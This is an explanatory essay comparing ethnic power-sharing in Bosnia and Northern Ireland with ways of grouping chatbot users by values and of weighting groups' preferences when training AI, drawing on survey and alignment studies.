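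The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2009 that the rules had served the legitimate aim of restoring peace, and that nobody could have made peace in 1995 without the consent of the three peoples. But it held, by 14 votes to three on the House of Peoples and 16 to one on the Presidency, that continuing to exclude the two men was discrimination. The judges pointed to the progress since the war, including a single professional army, and to the promises Bosnia had made when it joined the Council of Europe. Mainly, they reasoned that Bosnia could share power without shutting the Others out completely. They did not require it to give up power-sharing.

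Judge Giovanni Bonello dissented, accusing the majority of ignoring the war. He wrote that only the Dayton system had persuaded the fighters to "substitute dialogue for dynamite", and doubted that judges in Strasbourg could tell when it would be safe to dismantle that system. Judge Ljiljana Mijović, who dissented in part, complained that the majority had not said what other method would keep the ethnic balance.

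Bonello's argument explains why Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs needed guarantees against each other, but it does much less to explain why peace required excluding Roma and Jews, since neither had been a party to the war. Before the war, Bosnia's seven-member Presidency had two Muslims, two Croats, two Serbs and one member from the Others. That arrangement did not prevent the war, so it does not prove that including the Others is safe, but it answers Mijović's question about what an alternative might look like.

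The foreign mediators at Dayton had expected this conflict with human rights. They put a clause in the constitution that gave the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law, hoping it would help phase out the ethnic rules. But in 2006 Bosnia's Constitutional Court held that the Convention did not rank above the constitution, and parliament has not made the changes that Strasbourg asked for. In four more cases between 2014 and 2020, Strasbourg ruled in favour of an Albanian, a Bosniac living in the Republika Srpska, a Serb living in the Federation and a woman who described herself only as a citizen. The Bosniac and the Serb belonged to constituent peoples but lived in the wrong Entity to stand for the Presidency.

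Slaven Kovačević, who lived in Sarajevo, in the Federation, brought a different complaint, as a voter. He objected that he could vote only for a Bosniac or a Croat member of the Presidency, not for the Serb one. In August 2023 a chamber of seven judges ruled for him by six votes to one. They thought a parliamentary chamber made up only of the constituent peoples might have been acceptable if its only power were a narrowly defined veto. But the House of Peoples has full legislative powers, so the judges held that all parts of society should be represented in it.

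The government asked the Grand Chamber, the highest panel of the European Court of Human Rights, to rehear the case. In *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), the Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible on June 25, so the 2023 ruling no longer stood. It found that Kovačević had abused the right to complain by making gratuitous accusations against the court's then president and others, and by being deceptive about how he had declared his own ethnicity. It also found that he had not shown that the rules harmed him in particular. He compared himself with voters in the Republika Srpska, but they could not vote outside their Entity either. The Grand Chamber concluded that he was attacking the system in general.

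The Grand Chamber therefore did not decide whether the system discriminates against voters. It repeated that the rules on who may stand for office are discriminatory, and regretted that Bosnia had still not carried out the earlier judgments. The territorial rule also prevented Bosniacs and Croats in the Republika Srpska and Serbs in the Federation from standing for the Presidency unless they moved to the other entity. According to census figures in the case, these groups totaled roughly 260,000 people in 2013, about twice the number of Others.

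Faris Vehabović, the judge elected for Bosnia, dissented. He argued that a law barring all women from standing for election would also discriminate against every voter who wanted to elect a woman. The comparison is persuasive about the loss of choice, but it doesn't answer the majority's point that voters in both Entities lose in the same way. Vanspauwen (2025), in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina [GC]*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that the finding of abuse alone would have been enough to dismiss the case. He suspects that the judges added the second reason to discourage similar complaints from other Bosnian voters and to avoid another clash with a national constitution.

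Complaints from would-be office-holders can still succeed. Zlatan Begić, one of the Others, was a member of the House of Representatives, the chamber with no ethnic test for membership. In December 2022 two colleagues nominated him as its chair or deputy chair, but the house did not vote on the nomination because those three posts go to one Bosniac, one Croat and one Serb. The government argued that the posts mattered less than a seat in the Presidency or the House of Peoples. On February 3, 2026, seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found discrimination in *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, and the judgment became final on May 3.

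Bosnia's general election of October 4, 2026 again filled one Bosniac, one Croat and one Serb seat on the Presidency, according to early results in *Bosna Hersek'te Becirovic, Filipovic ve Cvijanovic seçim zaferini ilan etti*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Denis Bećirović, a Social Democrat backed by 14 parties, won the Bosniac seat and called the result a victory for a "civic" Bosnia. A reserved seat therefore does not have to go to a nationalist. Nationalists still did well overall, according to the headline of RFE/RL's *Nationalist Parties, Dodik Dominate Bosnian Election Amid Low Turnout*.

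### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland, which has shared power under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, mixes the corporate and liberal forms. Its rules for allocating seats and ministries are liberal. The Assembly reserves no seats for any community. After an election, the D'Hondt method divides most ministries among the parties according to their seats, and any party large enough for a share can take it or go into opposition.

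The corporate part is called community designation. Each Assembly member registers as a unionist, a nationalist or "Other". Unionists want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Some decisions, including the budget, need cross-community support, which a proposal can win in two ways. Under "parallel consent", it needs a majority of the members voting, including majorities of both the unionists and the nationalists. Under a "weighted majority", it needs 60% of the members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists.

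In May 2022, Northern Ireland elected an Assembly of 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 Others. Suppose every member votes on a budget, and all the nationalists, all the Others and 14 unionists support it. The budget fails despite having 67 of the 90 votes, because 14 of 37 unionists is less than the required 40%. If only the Others oppose the budget, it passes. Their votes count towards the total, but they have no threshold of their own, so 23 unionists can block a budget that everyone else supports, while the 18 Others cannot. A party that declines to choose a side because it wants to represent people on both therefore gives up some of its power.

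This led to an absurd situation in November 2001, when the Northern Ireland Assembly had to elect the unionist leader David Trimble as First Minister, with a nationalist as his deputy. About 70% of members voted for the pair, including all the nationalists, but they also needed a majority of the unionists and narrowly missed it. A few days later, three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither side, temporarily registered as unionists so that Trimble could be elected. Members can now change designation between elections only if they also change party.

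On most other matters a simple majority is enough, unless 30 members sign a "petition of concern", which forces a cross-community vote. The negotiators of the agreement intended this to protect each community from the other. But from 2011 to 2016 the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had 38 seats, enough to sign a petition alone. In November 2015 a narrow majority of the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the motion failed because the DUP had presented a petition and most unionists voted against it. Same-sex marriage has no obvious connection with whether Northern Ireland should be British or Irish. The DUP could argue that marriage mattered deeply to many of its voters, but that argument would justify a veto in almost any moral disagreement. Since 2022 a petition has needed signatures from at least two parties.

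McGarry and O'Leary defend the 1998 agreement in general but criticise designation, because it gives unionist and nationalist votes more weight than other members' votes. A rule that important decisions need at least 60% of the Assembly would treat all members alike, but it would protect a minority less reliably. With the seats won in 2022, this rule would require 54 votes, and the nationalists and Others together have 53. They could therefore pass a measure with the support of one unionist, even if the other 36 opposed it.

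### The record on peace and deadlock

Bosnia has not gone back to war in three decades. Northern Ireland's conflict killed about 3,500 people in the thirty years before the 1998 agreement, and political killings since then have been rare by comparison. Yet Cyprus and Lebanon also shared power among communities, and both had civil wars.

Deadlock has been common even where peace lasted. Between December 1999 and February 2024, Northern Ireland went without a working devolved government for about ten years in total. The two longest recent gaps began when one of the main parties withdrew, Sinn Féin in 2017 and the DUP in 2022. During the first of these gaps, the United Kingdom's parliament legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland despite the earlier veto.

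In Bosnia, the prospect of a veto often stops proposals before they reach a vote. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, assessed the system in a 2005 opinion, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in the Begić judgment. The Commission found that delegates had rarely used the vital interest veto, but that politicians did not put a proposal to the vote if they expected someone to veto it. This also strengthened whichever delegation was least willing to compromise. In the Commission's view, the combined vetoes made effective government "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The system had more or less worked only because of the High Representative, a foreign official who supervises the peace agreement and can impose laws.

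The Commission recommended abolishing the House of Peoples and defining vital interests narrowly, with a focus on language, education and culture. The veto would move to the House of Representatives, whose members have to find a majority for new laws. Delegates in the House of Peoples have little reason to care whether laws pass, because their chamber exists mainly to block them.

Defenders of power-sharing reply that critics compare it with a normal democracy, which was not an option. The realistic alternatives in Bosnia in 1995 were more war or rule by whichever group won. In Northern Ireland, fifty years of majority rule had kept Catholics almost entirely out of government. If the defenders are right, it is reasonable to accept slow government in exchange for peace.

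The case for power-sharing is strong for the years just after a war, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Countries usually adopt power-sharing when they are already in serious trouble, so poor results may be due more to that trouble than to the rules. NATO troops kept the peace in Bosnia, and the British and Irish governments worked together to sustain Northern Ireland's agreement, so nobody can say how much vetoes and reserved posts contributed to these successes on their own. Many critics also argue that such rules harden the divisions they manage.

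Even if the defenders are right, their argument covers only groups that could otherwise fight or refuse to be governed. Bosnia's Roma and Jews got no seats in 1995 largely because they had no army, so the peace agreement didn't need their consent. A developer who copied the corporate form, which reserves seats for named groups, would likewise tend to name the blocs large or loud enough to cause trouble. The developer also couldn't justify this by the need to end a war, since the blocs aren't fighting one.

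### A consociation for public AI

In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, the legal scholars Mei and Broyde (2025) propose a form of consociation for AI that does not start from warring peoples. They focus on AI that American public bodies use to allocate benefits, process immigration claims, assess criminal risk or regulate access to housing. They regard these uses as acts of government, and ask who authorised them. In their view, neither the European Union's rules nor the mix of American state laws gives a satisfactory answer. The European approach protects rights, but they think it treats companies' fear of fines as agreement with European values. In the United States, agencies often introduce such systems without a vote or a public debate, and people can complain only after something has gone wrong.

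Their alternative comes from sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Protestant political thought, including the work of the German jurist Johannes Althusius, who used the idea of consociation long before Lijphart. It has three principles. Covenant means the people and their representative institutions must authorise any AI system that exercises public power. Consociation means they do so through many communities instead of one national majority. A tribal government or a tenant council could approve or reject a system within its own domain, and a city or state could turn down federal money that required it to use one. The third principle, resistance, gives each person a right to refuse a system that imposes a moral view while claiming to be neutral. A credible threat of harm would be enough, and people would not have to prove that the system had already harmed them.

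The proposal mostly resembles autonomy, one of Lijphart's devices, combined with a veto that each community can use only within its own domain. That limit avoids some of the trouble in Bosnia and Northern Ireland, because one group's refusal does not paralyse everyone else. If one tenant council rejects a screening program, the next housing project can still use it. The proposal also identifies who speaks for the group. A tribal government or a tenant council can decide for its members, unlike a bloc found in survey data. The proposal is neither strictly corporate nor strictly liberal, because these bodies already exist for other reasons and nobody has to draw up a list of peoples.

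The proposal concerns systems that people cannot avoid because a public authority has chosen them, so it would do little for the man with the wedding invitation, who is using a company's chatbot and can close it. It also leaves some boundaries between domains unclear. For example, a member of a tribe may live in a city housing project with its own tenant council. If the tribal government rejects a program that the council has approved, each can claim the matter falls within its domain.

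Mei and Broyde's right of resistance is a real safeguard for dissenters within these bodies, and Bosnia has nothing like it for people who reject the three peoples' terms. If a tenant council voted 60 to 40 for a program that ranks applicants for larger flats and gives preference to married couples, a tenant who objected to that view of the family could still refuse to let the program assess her.

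However, this protection helps only people who want to refuse a system. Suppose the council rejects a different program that would handle repair requests in a day instead of a month, and 40 of its 100 tenants had wanted it. Their right to refuse a system does not entitle them to have one. The three principles also do not by themselves determine how the council must vote, whether it has to hear the 40 first, or what happens to a tenant who opts out. If the only alternative is a slower queue with a hostile clerk, few people will use their right to refuse.

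## Drawing the groups, and how well a label predicts a person's values

Unlike a tenant council, which can look up its tenants, a chatbot has no list of who belongs to bloc A or bloc B, so a designer who wants it to answer by bloc must first find a way to assign each user to one. The usual methods differ in what they need and in who decides which bloc a user belongs to.

| Method | What the system needs | Who controls it |
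|---|---|---|
| Declared membership | A statement from the user, such as "I belong to bloc B" | The user, who can keep quiet or change the answer |
| Demographic profile | Facts such as age, education, occupation and religion | The user supplies the facts, and the company decides what they imply |
| Country | A location or a language | Mostly the company, often without asking |
| Inference from conversation | Earlier messages, and a model that guesses from them | The company, and the user may never learn of the guess |

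A designer could also form clusters from how people vote on each question, which gives nobody a standing label.

Letting users declare their own group leaves the choice with them, as Bosnia's constitution does with ethnicity. The man with the wedding invitation can say that he belongs to bloc B, or say nothing. But his declaration doesn't show whether he is one of the bloc's 20 members who prefer R (follow the religious rule) or one of the ten who prefer S (decide for yourself). A demographic profile is even weaker evidence of his loyalties. The company might assume that a 60-year-old churchgoing farmer wants R, and the farmer couldn't object if he didn't know about the assumption.

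Language can stand in for country as a label without anybody intending it, so a bilingual user in Delhi could get answers that reflect different values by switching languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 21 models in five languages. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, while in Hindi some shifted towards tradition and economic security. A small Llama model, asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, mentioned inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but saving time and removing economic barriers in Hindi.

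Inferring a person's group from conversation requires no form, which makes the inference convenient and hard to contest. It can also be wrong, because people with similar values come from many different groups. *ExpertIVS* (2026), a project that simulates survey respondents from written accounts of their values, tested how well a model could infer a person's demographic details from such an account. Average accuracy ranged from 39.5% for Kenyans to 59.2% for Britons. Country was the easiest detail to infer, and the model always got it right for Germans.

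### What a perfect label would gain

Suppose the chatbot has an accurate record of everyone's bloc. Giving all 100 people S would still satisfy only 55 of them, while giving each bloc its majority answer, and S to the unaffiliated, would satisfy 65. The other 35 are 15 dissenters in bloc A, ten dissenters in bloc B and the ten people without a bloc, who all wanted the mixed answer, M.

The gain of ten comes entirely from bloc B. Twenty members get R, which they wanted, but the ten who prefer S are worse off even though their label is correct, because a chatbot that knew nothing about them would have given them S.

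Mistakes in placing people would reduce the gain quickly. If the chatbot put everyone in bloc A into bloc B, it would satisfy 15 of them instead of 45. If it put everyone in bloc B into bloc A, it would satisfy 10 of them instead of 20. So if it misplaces each person with probability e, the expected number of satisfied people is 65 − 40e. At an error rate of 25%, that number is 55, the same as if everyone were given S. Guessing between two blocs should be easier than recovering the demographic details in *ExpertIVS*, but a 25% error rate seems plausible for a system that has only a few messages to go on.

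### How much disagreement lies between groups

These results also depend on how different the blocs are. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) measures how closely people's values follow ethnic lines in 76 countries. The data come mainly from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics, trust and many other topics. The paper uses F_ST, a measure from population genetics that gives the share of all variation that lies between groups.

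*Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), a summary of the work for general readers, describes an imaginary society of two peoples, the Amhara and the Oromo, who are asked whether children should be obedient. If two-thirds of each people say yes, F_ST is zero, because knowing which people someone belongs to doesn't help predict their answer. If all the Amhara say yes and all the Oromo say no, F_ST is one.

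The wedding blocs fall between these extremes. If we draw two of the 90 bloc members at random, allowing the same person twice, the chance that they want different answers is 47.5%. If both come from the same bloc, the chance averages 39.8%, weighting the blocs by size. The difference is about 16% of the overall 47.5%, so F_ST is 0.16.

For real ethnic groups, Desmet and his co-authors found an average F_ST of 0.012, so 98.8% of the variation was among people of the same ethnicity. If a population had two groups of equal size and split evenly on a yes-or-no question, an F_ST of 0.012 would mean that about 55.5% of one group and 44.5% of the other said yes. Someone who knew a person's group could guess the answer correctly about 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

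Ethnic groups still differ in their average answers to many questions. The 2015 working-paper version of *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* detected differences on 43% of questions after allowing for age, sex, education and income, when chance alone would give 5%. The share was 67% in South Asia and 17% in Latin America. This is compatible with the tiny F_ST, because a survey of 1,500 people can detect a difference in averages that is of little use for predicting any one person's answer. Small differences can still have serious consequences. The paper also found that civil conflict was more likely in countries where values follow ethnic lines more closely, whereas ethnic diversity by itself had no such effect.

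The 2015 paper found that differences between countries account for about five times as much of the variation in people's values as differences between ethnic groups within a country, though most of the variation is still among people in the same country. But these findings come from answers to questions about God, abortion or national pride, and people mostly ask chatbots about other things.

Zhang and colleagues therefore directly measured what people want from a chatbot. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one asking for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the answers varied along one of two scales that political scientists often use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values,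 which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise autonomy and participation. People's choices varied widely within all five countries, and the pattern was much the same in each. The two scales were designed to account for differences between countries, but they did not do so on these requests.

The models' own answers in English varied much less. They matched the preferences of only 41% of people, meaning those who scored at or above the models' minimum on both scales. Higher scores mean more secular or more self-expressive choices. The other 59% may still have liked what the models produced. One of the four options was always an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and participants picked it 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The main analysis excluded these choices because the ordinary answers usually leaned the same way and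 would have skewed the scores. The study is better evidence that people in one country want different things than it is of how many are unhappy with current chatbots.

### Which labels predict which values

Ethnicity and nationality may be poor predictors of values partly because people don't choose them based on their beliefs. Religion should be a better predictor, at least on religious questions, and evidence from Singapore supports this. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey into 98 overlapping subgroups, each defined by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They recorded each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions.

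The subgroups differed most on religious values, where none of the 12 questions had the same top answer in every subgroup. They differed least on trust and membership of organisations. On 49 of the 214 questions, every subgroup had the same top answer, so a label would have made no difference to a system that gave people their subgroup's top answer. Age mattered for some economic questions. When asked how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich to help the poor, people aged 25 to 34 most often said 5 out of 10, while those over 65 most often said 10.

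Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method exaggerates how much members of a subgroup agree. On a ten-point question, the most common answer may be one that most members didn't give. They also warn that using that answer as a target could silence minorities within a subgroup.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) also argue in *DVMap* that country is too coarse a label. They measured disagreement among American respondents with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and about 1.1 when people split evenly among three answers. Nearly half the questions scored above 1.0. When they ranked attributes by how much each helped to predict an answer, religion, income or occupation ranked above country for some values.

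Their solution is to combine 11 attributes, including age, marital status, education and language, into a detailed profile. They then train a model only on cases where everyone with the same profile gave the same answer. But only about a third of the samples had a profile that overlapped with another. In the rest, the profile matched a single respondent, whose answer counted as the consensus. Adding attributes makes a group more uniform, but much of that uniformity comes from the group getting smaller.

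Labels appear to predict more in a study of 50,116 people in 30 countries. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and scored how close each respondent's answers were to each model's. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores. Adding 15 demographic variables, such as education, income and religion, raised this to between 27.8% and 42.8%.

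However, these percentages measure how far a person's answers are from a model's, not what the person values. Two people's answers can be equally far from a model's even if one person's are more religious and the other's are more hostile to religion. The results are more useful for identifying whom a default serves badly. The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, and that gap was wider than any between two groups in a single demographic category. Adjusting for differences in the countries' populations hardly changed it. Among the demographic groups, Muslims were furthest below the average in closeness to the models.

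How much country mattered also depended on the survey questions. When Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions about personal values, such as how much people identify with someone who values tradition, country explained much less for most models. They suggest that the broader questions partly capture a country's politics and media. A designer's choice of questions could therefore change whether nationality appears to matter.

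### What models do with a label

The evidence so far concerns how much a label could reveal to a system that used it perfectly, but language models don't use labels perfectly. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. Each model answered 55 questions three times, once with no information about the user, once with a short demographic profile, and once with a conversation instead of the profile.

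The researchers measured alignment by correlating the model's 55 answers with each person's own, then averaging over the 1,000 people. A score of 1 would mean the two sets of answers always rose and fell together. The profile raised the score by 0.029 to 0.269 in five of the seven models and slightly lowered it in the other two, which were smaller. The largest gain was in a Llama model that scored only 0.336 without the profile.

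To test whether the models preserved differences between individuals, they also calculated a homogenisation rate, which is how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the centre of that person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The centre is the median answer of the group's real members to each question. If a random member's answers replaced the model's, the rate would be about 50%, since that member is as likely to be closer to the centre as further away. When the models were given a profile, the rate was 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.8% for GPT-5.1.

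Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate to check whether the models were drifting towards the middle of every scale regardless of who the user was. In the five models that gained from profiles, the real labels produced significantly more homogenisation than the shuffled ones for all six attributes tested, so these models were moving towards the centre of the person's own group.

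The researchers call this stereotyping, which is a fair name for the result, but a high rate doesn't prove that the models failed to use better evidence. If a system has only someone's age, education and a few similar facts to go on, guessing near the group's centre is sensible, and a system that gave everyone exactly their group's median answer would have a rate close to 100%. The harm comes from treating such a guess as knowledge of the person. A chatbot that gives a dissenter in bloc B the answer R "because that is what you believe" makes this mistake even if R is the best guess for bloc B as a whole.

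When conversations replaced profiles, the average homogenisation rate fell from 66.2% to 43.8%, but the alignment scores don't clearly show that the models represented individuals better. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate dropped from 80.8% to 32.4%, yet its answers came no closer to the individual user's. Its alignment was 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investment, compared with 0.584 when it knew nothing about the user. For three other models, including Qwen2.5-72B, alignment was higher with conversations than with no information about the user.

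The scores may be disappointing because GPT-5 wrote the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained little about how a person differed from others with that profile. Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from another dataset, and in three of four models the answers again moved away from the groups' centres. This check measured only the distance from the group, not whether the answers suited the users.

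Other work has found that models exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones. In an American survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among simulated respondents. They explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but about 67% in one simulation. A model that hears a user describe himself as conservative may therefore be far too confident about his views on subjects like these.

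More information about the individual can help, but not always. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people described only by demographics gave answers that were too uniform. Adding some of a real person's survey answers made the simulated answers more varied. But in a preliminary test by Zhong and colleagues, adding a person's values to the demographic profile raised GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suspect the model treated the values as further signs of which group the person belonged to.

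### Labels against direct evidence

A label's usefulness depends on what other information the designer could use. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of information on the same prediction task. They turned the answers of 93,279 World Values Survey respondents into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model then predicted which statements each of 800 people would choose for questions whose answers it had not seen. Random guessing would be right 45.4% of the time.

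| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| Small model trained on demographics | 67.4% |
| The majority answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
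| Small model trained on people's statements | 73.5% |

Demographics improved GPT-4o's predictions by more than five points, about as much as 50 direct statements did. Even with demographics, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer, which is like giving all 100 people S. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, since the rule requires data on how tens of thousands of people answered. GPT-4o is also an old model, so we can infer little from its scores about what current models can do.

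The trained models make a better comparison, because they learned from the survey too. The one that used demographics beat the single common answer by about two and a half points, while the one that used people's own statements beat it by eight and a half. So the label helped, but by much less than the ten points it added in the wedding example. Finding the respondents who had answered most like the person worked as well as the trained model and needed no demographic categories.

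One result in the same paper favours labels. On a harder version of the task, with more finely graded statements, GPT-4o did better with demographics (40.7%) than with 200 of the person's statements (35.6%). This may be because an untrained model can use a familiar label more easily than a long list of opinions. Training removed most of this difficulty, and a small model that learned from people's statements reached about 60%.

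Training can also teach a model more about groups. In the Singapore study, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted a subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained seven smaller models on some subgroups and tested them on new combinations, such as age with religion. Their accuracy rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points, and the best reached 72%. Training narrowed the gap between subgroups in the share of correct answers, but widened the gap in how far off the wrong answers were. Before training, models were better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans, so a model can serve a Malay Muslim worse than a Chinese Protestant even when their labels are equally accurate.

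Zhu and colleagues had less success with their detailed profiles. Their trained model chose the right answer for 48.6% of new profiles, although they had removed the cases in which people with the same profile disagreed. GPT-4o scored 48.5% without the training. These scores aren't comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, because the questions and the number of possible answers differed.

### Where a weak label is still useful

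The case for labels is strongest when a designer needs to know about groups, as in a report of group averages, and doesn't have to predict what any particular member thinks. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) found that simulated people's answers broadly followed the patterns of real groups defined by continent, education and type of residence.

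Hiring annotators is a more important case. Davani and Prabhakaran (2025), two researchers at Google, report in *Building AI for the pluralistic society* that South Asian women were 53% less likely than White men to rate a conversation with a chatbot as safe. If a developer hired mostly White men, the resulting model could miss problems that many other users would notice. Hiring some South Asian women makes it more likely that somebody will object to an unsafe conversation, even if they wouldn't all object to the same ones.

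Google's researchers also try to avoid fixing the relevant groups in advance. They measure how much more the members of a group agree with each other than with outsiders to decide which groups of annotators matter for a given task, since a group might matter for judging insults but not medical advice. In simulations, recruiting annotators this way caught more of the safety problems that minority annotators had flagged, without adding more false alarms.

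Their work also suggests that some of these labels reflect differences in moral concerns. People in different regions disagreed about which sentences were offensive, but much of this was because they gave different weight to caring for others and to moral purity. A developer who can ask annotators about such concerns directly has less need to know their region. Similarly, in *ExpertIVS*, demographic details added little once the model had a full account of a person's values, but they helped it guess when that evidence was missing.

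In the wedding example, this suggests that the chatbot should treat a label as a starting guess that the user can easily correct. If the man says he belongs to bloc B, the chatbot can mention the religious rule early and ask how much weight he gives it. His reply is more informative than the label because it separates the 20 members who prefer R from the 10 who prefer S.

Developers can't ask every future user what should go into training, so they depend on annotators, who can choose only from the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues found that when models produced sets of four answers in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. A devout annotator who sees four secular answers can't record a preference for R. When the researchers told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, these shares rose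 to 60% and 53%. The instruction didn't mention any group, and nobody had to decide which annotators were devout. But when annotators disagree about these answers, the developer still has to decide how much each group's choices should count.

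## Weighing groups when an AI is trained

If a developer makes no deliberate choice, each group counts in proportion to the number of judgments its members supply. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that in ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns probabilities that are an average of the groups' own, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. The smaller a group's share and the more unusual its tastes, the worse the model fits it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when the annotators aren't representative of the public, the result follows an unstated rule for combining opinions rather than society's preferences.

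Other rules set the weights on purpose, and some notation makes them easier to compare. Let π(y) be the fraction of the time the chatbot gives answer y, and let p_g(y) be the fraction of group g that approves of y. The average fraction of group g that approves of the chatbot's answer is then V_g, the sum of π(y) × p_g(y) over all the answers. For the wedding question, assume that each of the 100 people approves only of the answer they prefer. If the chatbot always gives S (decide for yourself), V_A is 0.75 and V_B is 0.33.

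### Averages, with and without group size

The size-weighted average selects the policy with the highest Σ (n_g/n) V_g, where n_g is the number of people in group g and n is the total across all groups. With blocs A and B, S scores 55/90, or 61%, and R (follow the religious rule) scores 39%, so the best policy is to give S every time. Dividing people into blocs makes no difference here, because multiplying each bloc's approval rate by its size just counts the people who approve.

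This resembles proportionality, Lijphart's device of giving communities seats in line with their numbers, except that R gets no answers. A party with 39% of the vote would still get seats in parliament.

A designer can instead give every group the same weight and maximise (1/G) Σ V_g, where G is the number of groups. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses this average as a baseline for its own method, with countries as the groups in one test and American demographic groups in another. On the wedding question, S scores 54% and R scores 46%. Each member of bloc B now counts twice as much as a member of bloc A, but the chatbot still always gives S. Srewa and colleagues object that averaging builds a majority's bias into the model. Since this average ignores population, however, that majority is a majority of groups, not of people, and ten small countries that agreed would outweigh a large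 one.

To make the blocs' equality show in the answers, each bloc could cast one vote for the answer most of its members prefer, and the chatbot could give each answer in proportion to its votes. Bloc A votes for S and bloc B for R, so each answer appears half the time. Bosnia's House of Peoples similarly has five delegates for each constituent people, whatever its size. But Bosnia's constitution fixes the list of peoples, while a developer can redraw the blocs before the next training run.

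Suppose the developer splits bloc B into its 20 members who prefer R and its 10 who prefer S. Two of the three votes now go to S, so R's share falls from a half to a third, though nobody has changed their mind. If the developer had instead split only bloc A this way, R's share would have risen to two-thirds.

### The max-min rule

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training a separate reward model for each group and then choosing the policy that is best for the worst-served group. This max-min rule maximises the smallest V_g in the notation above. The full version also subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, an algorithm can sort the annotators into groups by their choices.

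If the chatbot gives S a fraction s of the time and R otherwise, V_A is 0.25 + 0.5s and V_B is 0.67 − 0.33s. Giving S more often helps bloc A and hurts bloc B, so the worse-served bloc does best when V_A and V_B are equal, at s = 0.5. Each bloc then approves of half the answers. On average, 45 of the 100 people get the answer they prefer, compared with 55 if the chatbot always gives S.

The ten people who prefer M (the mixed answer) get nothing, because they aren't a recognised group. If the developer recognises them as a third group, M, S and R each make up a third of the answers. Every group's approval falls to a third, and on average only 33 people get their own answer. The ten now receive M far more often than their numbers justify, and a group of one would have had the same effect.

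Splitting bloc B makes no difference under max-min. Its R supporters and its S supporters would each approve of half the answers, just as the whole bloc did. The result depends on which views groups hold, not on how many groups hold them. Max-min also favors compromise, so if everybody found M acceptable, the chatbot would give M every time.

Max-min is closest to the mutual veto, because under both a small group can stop a policy that serves it badly. But a veto leaves things as they were and can cause deadlock, while max-min always produces a policy. A community with a veto also decides when to use it. Under max-min, the reward models determine which group is worst off, and no group can give up its protection in exchange for something else.

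That comparison between groups is open to question because choices between two answers show only the gap between the answers' scores. If developers added five points to every score in bloc B's reward model, the model would fit the bloc's choices equally well, but a different bloc might seem worst served. Developers therefore need a common scale, such as the approval rates used here, and they have to justify it separately.

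It also matters whether the developer looks for the worst-served group across the whole policy or for each answer. Srewa and colleagues test the per-answer version. On the wedding question, the lowest approval in any bloc is 33% for S and 25% for R, so that version would always give S.

Their method, APPA, gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far, while keeping some weight on the rest. If past approval had been 0.75 for bloc A and 0.33 for bloc B, it would give bloc B about 98% of the weight. In tests on three small models, APPA improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28% compared with averaging. Overall results were also better than with the minimum in most tests. The tests used a trained predictor of each group's opinions, so they show how the weighting works but not whether the groups would be satisfied.

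### Minorities with too little data

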